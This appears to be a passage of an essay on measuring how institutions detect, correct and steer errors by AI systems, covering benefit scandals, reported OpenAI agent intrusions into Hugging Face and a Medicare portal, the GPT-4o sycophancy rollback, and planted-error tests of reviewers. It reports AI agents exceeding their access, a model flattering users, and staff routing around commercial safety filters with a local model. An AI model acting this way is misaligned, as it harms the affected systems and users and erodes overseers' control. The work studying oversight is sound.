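Even alert staff can be unable to trace AI-caused errors. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes a 2026 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department gave clinical staff AI chat tools but had no way to identify the records staff created with them, so it couldn't later check those records for safety problems. A doctor could correct one faulty note without anyone being able to find the others like it.

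### Errors that nobody has fixed or found

Suppose an agency's AI makes 100 wrong decisions on the same day, and the agency corrects 60 of them over the next 180 days, one every three days. The median correction time for those 60 is about 90 days, when the agency makes the 30th correction. The median for all 100 is about 150 days, because the agency doesn't reach half of them until the 50th correction. Calculating the median from completed corrections alone therefore underestimates the median for all the errors by 60 days.

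Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they deal with it by drawing a survival curve. For errors, the curve gives the share still uncorrected at each age. The usual method, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, multiplies together the shares that survive each period:

share uncorrected = product of (1 − errors fixed / errors open at the start of the period).

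In the following example, 100 errors occur at different times, and the study ends before some of them are three months old.

| Month since the error | Open at the start | Fixed | Study ends before the next month | Share still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 16 | 64% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 48% |

The agency fixes 44 errors, half of them by early in the second month. But the estimated share of all errors still unfixed doesn't fall below 50% until late in the third. This estimate assumes that errors that drop out of the study would have taken as long to fix as the rest. That is reasonable if they drop out because they are recent, but not if staff close difficult cases without fixing them to tidy the log.

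A survival curve accounts for errors that somebody has logged but not fixed, but it leaves out errors that nobody has found. To estimate how many there are, the agency could re-decide a random sample of old claims. Suppose it re-checks 1,000 claims from a year ago and finds 20 wrong decisions, 8 of which it had already corrected. That would suggest that about 60% of the errors from that time remain uncorrected after a year. Samples from three, six and 24 months ago would add more points to the curve. Re-checking 1,000 claims would take 500 hours, a sixth of the reviewers' monthly time, and the estimate would still be rough, because 12 uncorrected errors out of 20 are compatible with a true share of about 36% to 81%.

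Some errors are discovered only by luck. Two independent researchers searching the open web found two months of activity by OpenAI agents on a German wiki, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. OpenAI's own monitoring had not caught it. The company discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it, and did not immediately explain what it had known beforehand, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Average correction times leave out errors that nobody finds, so OpenAI's average might have looked better if the researchers had missed this one.

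The trend also depends on how analysts group the errors. If an agency made an error in June and repaired it by the end of July, the correction took at most two months. So if analysts group repaired errors by the month in which they occurred, the latest months will always seem to show faster correction. Grouping them by month of discovery instead makes institutions that search hard for old errors look slower. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. Every old incident the company finds will raise its average correction time, even though a capable institution ought to look for such incidents.

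### The error backlog

The error backlog is the number of errors that an institution knows about and hasn't yet corrected. When it is steady,

backlog = errors noticed per month × mean repair time in months,

where repair time starts when somebody notices the error. If the agency notices 270 errors a month and takes two months on average to repair one, its backlog is 540. Queueing theorists call this Little's law, and it holds whatever order the staff work in.

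Repair time depends heavily on how close the staff are to their limit. Suppose one team handles errors one at a time and can repair 300 a month on average. If errors come in at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives a mean repair time of 1/(300 − errors noticed per month) months.

| Errors noticed per month | Mean repair time | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 days | 2 |
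| 270 | 1 day | 9 |
| 290 | 3 days | 29 |
| 297 | 10 days | 99 |

When errors rise 10%, from 270 to 297 a month, repairs take ten times as long, even though the same team works just as hard. Repairs would slow just as much if the agency still noticed 270 errors a month but the team could repair only 273. The number of errors noticed distinguishes the two cases. Above 300 errors a month, the backlog keeps growing and the formulas no longer apply. Overload is enough to cause the slower recovery here, though slower recovery is also one of the statistical signs of an approaching tipping point.

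The backlog can also shrink because reviewers become careless. If they notice only 135 of the 270 errors, the mean repair time drops to under five hours and the backlog to less than one error. A manager who watched only these two numbers would think the reviewers were doing better.

### Two benefit systems

Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt used simpler automation than today's AI systems, but they closely resemble the invented agency and are old enough that the later stages of correction have already happened.

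Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system accused people of fraud when records about their claims and earnings disagreed, often without any human review. The agency ended the fully automated accusations in August 2015, after 22 months. It later re-examined about 22,000 of them and found that more than nine in ten were wrong. Claimants sued in September 2015, and much of the delay that followed was over legal questions, such as whether they had sued in time. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, seven years after the agency had ended the automated accusations.

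In this case, people notice the error at different times. A falsely accused claimant knows immediately that the accusation is wrong, long before the agency accepts that its system is at fault.

Robodebt spread Australian welfare recipients' annual income figures from the tax office evenly over the year and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported. A student who earned $13,000 during six months of work, and nothing during six months on benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight and to owe money back. The manual phase began in July 2015, the online phase began in July 2016 and the programme ended in November 2019, according to a member of the public's information request on the website Right to Know. By these unofficial dates, the errors continued for 52 months from the start of the manual phase, or 40 months from the start of the online phase.

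The royal commission on Robodebt, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. Some officials therefore knew of the fault before the scheme produced its first wrong debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and promised in May 2020 to refund about 470,000 debts. Nearly all the delay was in deciding to act, and better monitoring would have done little to shorten it because the people in charge had been warned and continued anyway.

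### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents entered a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both incidents have unusually detailed first-hand chronologies. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day.

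| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| The victim detects it | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI detects it | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI links it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First containment | 20 July, by OpenAI | 15 September, by the Australian agency |
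| OpenAI or the government tells the public | 21 July | Late September |

Based on these dates, OpenAI began containing the Hugging Face incident one day after detecting it and nine days after the intrusion began. But its staff had seen signs of trouble earlier. On 27 June, an alert led them to unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. An outage followed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs over the next two days and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were on the public internet again on 8 July. Containment began 23 days after the 27 June alert.

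Both figures are correct, but they measure different abilities. The one-day figure shows that OpenAI could act quickly once it recognised an emergency, while the 23-day figure includes the time it took to recognise one. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

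The repairs of 5 and 6 July also show why a correction log needs a rule for errors that recur. A log that closed the error when tests resumed on 7 July would list one error that OpenAI corrected within days, then a separate error. A log that kept the error open until its cause was gone would list a single, much longer one. Either rule is defensible, since the agents did find a new way out in July, but an institution that changes its rule midway will create a false trend in its correction times.

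The period studied also affects measurements of correction time. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An analyst with data from that week alone would miss the June warning and have to record the intrusion as an error OpenAI hadn't yet noticed.

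Containment wasn't complete on 20 July either. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family. Measuring correction time therefore requires separate dates for the first and last containment steps.

The Medicare incident lasted 88 days from intrusion to containment. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia, which runs the portal, took the last five days. It overlooked OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox, and began validating the report after the weekend. It took the portal offline at 6 pm on 15 September, the day it confirmed the vulnerability. The agency's staff did this without the prime minister, whose office heard about the incident four days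 later.

Services Australia did fairly well if the five days are counted from OpenAI's email, but that figure measures only how quickly the agency responds after someone else notices the problem. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed the breach might not have been discovered without its email. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that a 2024 audit rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". One incident is too little evidence to tell whether they have improved since.

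The same agency, under its earlier name, ran Robodebt for more than three years. Its staff probably didn't improve enough in between to explain a correction hundreds of times faster. The portal was an ageing website of aggregate statistics that few people would miss for a while, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up savings the government had promised in its budget. Correction time depends on how much an institution would lose by stopping as well as on its ability to stop, so comparisons make sense only between errors of a similar kind.

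### Recovery time in software operations

Software companies have measured recovery for decades. They usually report the mean time to detect a failure, to acknowledge an alert, and to restore service (MTTR). The R in MTTR can stand for repair, recovery, response or resolution, and teams start timing at different points. DORA, a research programme at Google, uses a narrower measure, failed deployment recovery time, which covers only failures that follow a software change and need immediate attention. It excludes events such as power cuts, which reveal little about how well a team manages its own changes.

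These measures cover the stages from noticing a problem to stopping it. They suit outages, which are easy to notice and largely over once the service works again. Many AI errors are hard to notice and still need correcting after the system is fixed. A wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal, and restoring the previous version of the AI doesn't pay the claimant. A benefits agency that adopted its software team's MTTR metric could report a recovery time of two hours while thousands of people waited months for their money.

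Averages over few incidents also fluctuate widely. If an institution has 20 incidents a year with a true mean correction time of ten days, and individual times follow the exponential distribution common in queueing models, the yearly average will fall between about 6 and 15 days in 19 years out of 20. A fall from 14 days to 7 could therefore easily be due to chance. Real correction times are probably more uneven than this, because a single long-running error such as Robodebt can add more to the average than a hundred minor faults. It is therefore better to publish the survival curve, or at least the median correction time and the age of the oldest open error.

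### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, covers many institutions, but two entries in its list of incidents involving the *Government of Australia* lack the dates needed to calculate correction times. The Medicare entry has one date, 18 June 2026, which was already 19 June in Australia, and gives no date for OpenAI's notification to the government. The other entry includes the consulting firm Deloitte's correction of a report with faulty citations and its partial refund, but dates neither.

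Entries in the AI Incident Database can also have a "timing" field, but it records the stage in an AI system's life when the risk arises, such as after deployment, rather than how long the harm lasted. Each entry also has a timeline of news reports, and the first report gives the latest possible date for noticing, since somebody must have noticed the problem before a journalist could write about it. In the Medicare case, using that date would suggest that the intrusion went unnoticed for about 14 weeks, when somebody had noticed it within eight.

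Adding a date for each stage would make the collection far more useful, even if many of the dates were blank. Companies would have to supply most of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Australia has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents.

### When a second AI makes the repairs

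Hugging Face detected the July intrusion largely with the help of a language model that sorted its security alerts. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours rather than the usual days.

Faster correction is good for the institution, but it is unclear what it implies about the people. Suppose the benefits agency introduces a second AI that finds and repairs the first one's errors. Of 1,000 errors a month, it repairs 950 within an hour, and staff repair the other 50 in 30 days each. The median correction time is at most an hour, and the mean is about a day and a half. Over the next two years, the experienced caseworkers leave, and staff come to take 60 days to repair each error. The median doesn't change. The mean doubles to about three days, which still looks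 like a large improvement if the agency used to take ten days to correct each error. If the second AI then fails, staff who have been repairing 50 errors a month will have to repair all 1,000.

One could object that people have always relied on tools, and that a fire brigade doesn't lose its capacity by relying on smoke alarms. In some cases there is no manual alternative. According to Information Age, OpenAI uses AI models to help it search about 50 petabytes of logs for other incidents. If all of that were plain text, one person would need some 60 million years of non-stop reading to get through it, so it would be absurd to require that people be able to do this work by hand.

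The objection is right about searching, but not about every stage. People can let the second AI read the logs and still decide what counts as an error, check a sample of the findings and choose the remedy. They have lost steering capacity if the AI does those things too and nobody could take over. If the agency's repair system treats a harsh but lawful refusal as correct, it will leave the refusal in place, even when the minister wants more generous decisions.

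Mistakes that both AI systems make will never enter the correction log. A fast correction can be wrong, so the agency should also count how many corrections it has to redo.

Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers. This is evidence that they understood the task well enough to replace a tool during an emergency, which is a valuable form of steering capacity. It isn't evidence that they could have managed without AI, because the replacement was also an AI model.

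An institution can keep the two kinds of recovery apart by recording whether a person or an AI completed each stage, and publishing the correction time for errors that people handled as a separate series. As the second AI improves, that correction time will rise even if staff are as capable as ever, because they will be left with only the hardest errors. Sending staff a small random share of ordinary errors, without telling them what the second AI concluded, would give them a comparable workload from year to year. In the example, 20 of the 950 errors a month would be enough to follow the trend over a year or two, though some claimants would have to wait longer than an hour.

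## Whether AI-run processes respond to policy changes

An agency that finds and repairs every error quickly may still be unable to make its AI system follow a new rule. Policy response, the last of the five series, directly measures whether an AI-run process changes when people want it to do something different, so it is the series closest to the definition of steering capacity.

### Delay, size, settling time and gap

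Suppose the minister changes how the benefits agency counts income from casual work. The old and new rules give different results for about 1,000 claims a week. Each week, caseworkers re-decide a sample of these claims by hand to see which rules the AI applied.

| Weeks after the minister's decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of affected claims in which the AI applies the new rule | 0% | 40% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
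| Affected claims in which it still applies the old rule | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 100 |

Four quantities describe the response.

- The delay is the time until half of the final change has arrived. The share ends at 90%, so the halfway mark is 45%, which it passes between weeks one and two.
- The size of the change is the difference between the first and final levels, here 90 percentage points.
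- The time to settle is how long the share takes to come within a chosen distance of its final level and stay there. It is four weeks if the agency allows a margin of 2 points, but three weeks if it allows 5.
- The remaining gap is the distance between the final level and the intended one. The minister wanted 100%, so the gap is 10 points.

The AI applies the wrong rule to 2,250 claims over these six weeks, and will keep applying it to about 100 a week until somebody closes the gap.

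A short delay means little if the change was small. If the share had reached 10% in the first week and stayed there, half of the final change would have happened within days, faster than in the example, but the gap would have been 90 points.

The share also has to cover only the affected claims. The two rules agree on about 96% of all claims, so the share of all claims in line with the new policy would be about 96% before anyone changed anything and more than 99% at the end.

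The agency should measure the delay from the minister's decision. If officials and the supplier need five months to turn the decision into an instruction the system can use, measuring from the day a technician installs the instruction would still show a delay of little more than a week. It also matters whose claims remain. If the 100 remaining claims are a random mixture, the next software update may fix them, but if they all come from people whose employers issue handwritten payslips, the old policy still applies to that group.

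### Compliance on paper and effects on people's lives

The agency could rewrite its manual and the AI's instructions on the day the minister decides. It would then comply fully on paper in week 0, even though the AI would not yet be applying the new rule to any of the affected claims.

The policy's effect on people's lives shows whether the policy was a good idea and whether circumstances favoured it, but it is poor evidence of whether the agency can steer its AI. Suppose the minister wanted claimants to take more casual work. The AI might apply the new rule perfectly in a region with no such work, so nothing changes for claimants. Or a good harvest might raise casual earnings while the AI still applies the old rule.

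### Interrupted time-series analysis

The agency's caseworkers can check which rule the AI applied. A researcher outside the agency may have only published monthly figures, such as the percentage of claims refused. Interrupted time-series analysis estimates the response from such figures by comparing what happened after the change with what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. A common version fits the equation

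refusal rate in month t = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T).

T is the month of the change, and A is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

Suppose the refusal rate for casual workers' claims falls by half a point a month, from 30% in month 1 to 24.5% in month 12. The new rule starts in month 13, when the rate is 20%, and by month 24 the rate has fallen to 14.5%. The average for the second year is 10 points below the average for the first. But the old trend would have produced 24% in month 13 and 18.5% in month 24, so in the equation the new rule accounts for only 4 of those points (c = −4, d = 0), and the other 6 come from the decline that was already under way.

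The method depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the estimate can go wrong in several ordinary situations.

People may act before the change takes effect. If the government announces a more generous rule two months ahead, claimants who expect a refusal under the old rule may wait to apply. Refusals then dip in months 11 and 12, which makes the fitted trend too steep and the new rule's effect look smaller than it was. Leaving out the months between the announcement and the start date reduces this error.

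An agency may also introduce a rule in phases. If a quarter of its offices start each month, and each complies overnight, the share of offices following the rule rises from 25% to 100% over four months. A researcher who doesn't know the schedule will think the process responded slowly, although each office responded immediately. Measuring each office's response from its start date avoids this error, and offices that haven't started yet provide a comparison group.

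Simultaneous changes are harder to separate. If the supplier installs a new version of the AI on the day the rule changes, the equation will show a single jump that combines both effects, and no amount of data from that agency alone can separate them.

### How OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model

OpenAI had both of the last two problems in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

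| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | OpenAI rolls out the update |
| Sunday 27 | Staff see that the model isn't behaving as they want |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes around 24 hours |

OpenAI took about two days from recognising the problem to restore the old model, and hours to put a partial remedy in place. These times cover only the installation of the remedies. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its account includes no daily figures for how sycophantic the model was. It is therefore unknown how much the remedies changed the model's behaviour or how far that behaviour remained from what OpenAI intended.

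Even with daily figures, interrupted time-series analysis would have trouble separating the effect of the new system prompt from that of the restored model, because OpenAI introduced them within about a day of each other. Free users got the old model back overnight and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). For some hours, paying users had only the new prompt while free users had both the prompt and the old model. Comparing the two groups during those hours would have given a rough estimate of what restoring the model added, if they otherwise used ChatGPT in similar ways.

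Restoring an earlier version is also an easy policy change, because the desired behaviour already exists in a stored file. Making GPT-4o less sycophantic than it had ever been would have been a harder test.

OpenAI's written policy hadn't changed. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic. An institution that measures its AI's behaviour only after changing a policy will miss this kind of drift. *SpecEval* (2025), which cites the GPT-4o update as an example, describes a test that could run on a regular schedule. One language model writes prompts to probe each statement in a developer's specification, the model under test answers them, and a third model judges the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with an average of 84% on Anthropic's own document. The judge is mainly a model from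 the same developer as the model under test, so the score measures consistency and could miss a fault that both models share.

### California's two-minute rule for driverless cars

A few laws set a deadline for the response. The California rules that abolished disengagement reports also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, such as one around a fire. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving a closure message.

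The deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. The California DMV changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute's wording after commenters objected that the draft went further. In its public summary, the DMV says more broadly that cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, and that it can restrict or suspend a company's permit for violations, but it gives no time limit for leaving.

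Suppose 40 cars are inside a closed area, and the company sends the instruction after 90 seconds. Thirty-six cars leave, half of them within six minutes of the official's message, and the other four stall. The company has met its deadline, but the policy response has a delay of six minutes and a remaining gap of 10%.

Neither the California DMV nor the companies seem to have published figures on how often fleets meet the deadline or how quickly the cars leave. The DMV's summary of its new reporting requirements doesn't mention responses to emergency messages. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a newer law that will require companies to report how quickly they respond to incidents and will fine them if a car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. The law doesn't apply until July 2028.

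Until then, the evidence is anecdotal and mostly concerns other situations. On 4 July 2026, three days after the two-minute rule took effect, robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes during San Francisco's fireworks, although the city had planned a restricted zone in advance. Some took three to four hours to remove, partly because tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. This didn't breach the two-minute rule, because the zone was for a planned event, not an emergency. But notice of the zone came much more than two minutes ahead, so the episode is a reason to doubt that robotaxis will always leave an area quickly when instructed to.

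The two-minute clock also leaves out the time officials spend reaching the company. During a power cut in December 2025, San Francisco officials could not reach Waymo until the mayor called personally (CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*). In another incident, someone waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency line, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on reporting by Wired. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. They also have up to 30 business days, about six weeks, to give officials who want to use the system the information they need to start.

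The response to an order to stop altogether is easier to measure. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026 after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". Researchers could calculate the delay and the gap from the times and number of freeway trips after the order. But stopping is the simplest thing to ask of a fleet, so changing how the cars drive through roadworks would reveal more about whether people can redirect it.

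### The same case under a different policy

Laboratory tests can measure the response more exactly, because researchers set the new policy and know which cases it affects. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses 50,000 social media posts and a policy change that alters the correct label of 10,000 of them. A system that labelled every post correctly under the old policy and ignored the new one would still score 80% overall, but it would score zero on the 10,000 affected posts.

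*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change their answers correctly when a moderation policy changes. It pairs each of 265 images with about seven or eight versions of a policy, and almost every image is acceptable under some versions and forbidden under others. For example, a medical photograph showing nudity might be acceptable on an educational site but not on a children's one. The policy shift score gives credit only when a model correctly changes its answer for the same image.

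| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety filter | 51.4% | 1.6 |

Llama Guard's answers hardly followed the policy, and its accuracy of 51% is about what guessing would achieve. Song and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of policies that give opposite answers for the same image, and it scored 72.1. Its accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy used in training but only 70% on new kinds, so an agency that buys such a model should test it on policies the supplier has never seen. Developers have since released successors to the three general-purpose models in the table, which may do better.

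Stable answers aren't always a bad sign. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two models gave the same verdict on 95% and 96% of randomly chosen posts, regardless of how much policy detail they received. Most random posts probably break no rule, and a longer explanation of the same policy shouldn't change many verdicts. The result would be worrying only if the added detail should have changed more verdicts.

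### Whether models follow revised instructions

When an institution withdraws a rule, its AI may continue to apply it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested this with 67 programming tasks. A simulated user told the model to add several extra functions to its code, then withdrew the request for one of them, and a program checked whether the code still included that function. A small model (about eight billion parameters) still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when there were two extra functions and in 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models almost never included it.

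That result suggests that better models will solve the problem, at least in short tasks with clear instructions, but *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) is less reassuring. It tested eight models on code, databases, actions and mathematics. When the user proposed a change during the conversation and then accepted it, average accuracy was 5.6 points lower than in a conversation with no proposal. When the user rejected the proposal, leaving the task unchanged, accuracy was 8.1 points lower. Extra discussion that altered nothing also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so most of the first drop was not due to the change. Two recent models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, kept at least 85% accuracy on code throughout, but models in general lost more in the other three areas, which have more in common with a benefits decision than code does.

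Several laboratory experiments distinguish compliance on paper, where a model states a rule, from actually following the rule. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained a small model to list, before each answer, the rules in force and the rules the user had withdrawn. In conversations like those it had trained on, the list was exactly right 92% of the time. But the model acted on withdrawn rules in 26% of the cases that could reveal this, compared with 11% before training. The figure fell to 4% only after they also trained the model to prefer answers that dropped the old rule over answers that kept it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives a simpler example from a simulated household. A model received a new task and correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, but put the phone it was holding in the drawer, as the old task required.

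Agents can retrieve a policy and still fail to follow it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer-service agent had to offer an unhappy customer a service credit before considering a refund. The agent retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials across three designs, but it offered the credit in only 20 of 30 trials with each of two designs and 14 of 30 with the third. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had opened the right document would have reported 99% compliance instead of 60%.

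The wording of a withdrawal also matters, but the evidence on how to word it conflicts. Zhu found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawn rule made the small model less likely to act on it, though a fresh list of current rules worked about three times as well. Varshney and Yadav found that listing withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading made their small model much more likely to act on them. In one set of conversations, it did so in 38% of cases with such a list, 15% with a list of current rules only, and 13% with no list. The results may differ because Zhu tested code, while Varshney and Yadav mostly tested the format of text. Both results favour giving the AI a clean statement of the current policy instead of a history of amendments.

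Old information may also persist outside the instructions. Many agents store earlier facts and decisions and search them when they act. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested what happens after someone marks a stored fact as withdrawn.

| Remedy | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the agent's output against a list of withdrawn facts | 18.1% |
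| Removing withdrawn facts before the model sees them | 0 of 1,620 |

The instruction helped little because the model had no information about which facts were out of date. If the benefits agency's AI searches past decisions, the agency will need a way to exclude those made under the old income rule from the results when it adopts a new one. To do that, someone at the agency has to know that the AI searches past decisions.

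These experiments mostly measure the size of the response and the remaining gap. They reveal little about delay, because a researcher can change a model's instructions in seconds, whereas an institution may first need a legal opinion, a contract amendment and a slot in the supplier's schedule.

### Managers who ask only for easy changes

Suppose the agency makes ten policy changes in a year. Six are simple, such as a new income limit, and reach 95% of the affected claims. The other four are difficult, such as a new test of disability, and reach only 50%. The average is 77%. The managers learn from this, and the next year they propose ten simple changes, which again reach 95%. The measured response has risen by 18 points, but nobody is any better at changing the system, and the agency has given up on difficult policies.

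One can defend the managers, since difficult changes are expensive and claimants may lose nothing if the minister is content with simple ones. In Dowding's terms, though, such an agency is lucky rather than powerful. Its record is good only because nobody has wanted difficult changes, so a new minister who wants them could not tell from that record whether the agency can make them.

The agency can correct for part of this by logging every request for a policy change, including those that managers drop or water down because the system can't handle them. If managers dropped four difficult requests in the second year, and the agency counted these as changes with no response, the average would be 68%, lower than the year before. The log would still miss ideas that staff never put forward because they know they would be rejected. Court rulings and new laws help here because managers can't choose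 them. There may be only one or two a year, and they differ in difficulty, so somebody should rate how hard each one is before the work begins, since people rating them afterwards would tend to label the failures as hard.

### A process that follows mistaken instructions

Suppose the minister decides that the agency should ignore the first $200 of casual earnings each month, and an official types $2,000 by mistake. The AI applies the typed figure to every affected claim from the first day. The delay and the remaining gap are both close to zero, but every claimant who earns more than $200 a month is overpaid.

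The perfect score is correct, because the process does respond to instructions, and an official who spots the slip can reverse it just as fast. But steering capacity also includes noticing what the process does, which the four quantities don't measure. As AI systems follow instructions more reliably, the result depends more on whether people give the right instructions and check what follows.

An AI system that held a policy change for three days until someone confirmed the amount would appear less responsive because the measured delay would be three days longer, although the pause might save the agency millions. The agency should therefore record time spent on such queries separately. It matters more whether the AI applies the figure once an official confirms it. If the AI still refuses, the agency no longer controls the decision, even if the AI happens to be right.

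To detect the mistake, the agency has to compare the AI's decisions with what the minister intended, not with what the official typed. Before the change, caseworkers could decide 50 test claims by hand from the minister's own statement of the policy, which would take about 25 hours, and then compare the AI's decisions with theirs. *PolicyBank* (2026) has a useful design for choosing such cases. For each clarification of a policy, it tests an agent on a simplified case, a case that raises the same issue with a different customer, and a complicated case with distractions. One test claim from someone who earns $900 a month would expose the extra zero in the income rule.

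## Testing human correction with planted errors and drills

A test claim like that one checks whether the AI follows the minister's policy. The agency can check its reviewers in much the same way, by giving them proposals it knows are wrong.

An agency needs to test reviewers with planted errors because it can't calculate their hit rate, the share of wrong proposals they catch, from an ordinary log. The wrong proposals they catch appear in the log as overrides, but the ones they miss look like any other approval, so nobody knows the total. When the agency deliberately inserts errors, it knows how many there are. If it plants 100 wrong proposals in a month and reviewers reject 80, it can estimate the hit rate at 80%.

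### How many planted errors are enough

The estimate varies by chance. If the true hit rate is h and the agency plants n errors a month, then in about 95 months out of 100 the estimate will fall within

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

of the truth. With h at 80% and n at 100, that is about 8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors. Comparing two months is harder because both estimates vary, and with 100 planted errors in each, a change of less than 11 points could easily be chance. A whole year's 1,200 bring the margin down to just over 2 points.

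Reviewing 100 planted errors at 12 minutes each takes 20 of the reviewers' 3,000 hours, plus the time to prepare them. The alternative is to re-check approved proposals, but finding each error this way takes much longer as the AI improves. If only 0.1% of proposals are wrong, the agency would have to spend 50,000 hours re-deciding all 100,000 to find 100 real errors.

Once the agency has a hit rate, it can also estimate how many errors the AI makes, because

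wrong proposals = justified overrides / hit rate.

Planted errors distinguish the two histories that produced almost the same override rate. Re-checking the overrides would find 2,400 justified ones in the first history, where the AI improved, and 3,000 in the second, where the reviewers weakened. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors in the first history, the AI made about 3,000 errors that month (2,400 / 0.8). If they catch 30 of 100 in the second, it made about 10,000 (3,000 / 0.3). Sampling error puts the second figure between about 7,700 and 14,300, still far more than 3,000.

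All of this assumes that reviewers catch planted errors as often as genuine ones. Suppose 70% of the AI's errors are misread incomes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 30% are overlooked documents, of which they catch 40%. Overall, they catch 75% of the AI's errors. If every planted error is a misread income, the estimate will be 90%, and planting more of them will only make the wrong figure look more precise. The agency could copy genuine past errors in the right proportions, but it only knows about errors that somebody has found. The test will omit the kinds that everyone misses, so the estimate will probably still be too high.

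A reviewer who rejected every proposal would score 100% on planted errors, so the agency also has to count how often reviewers reject proposals that experienced caseworkers have confirmed as correct.

### Anthropic's dangerous commands

In 2026 Anthropic used a planted error to test people supervising a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

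The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check that Anthropic uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining cells can be calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
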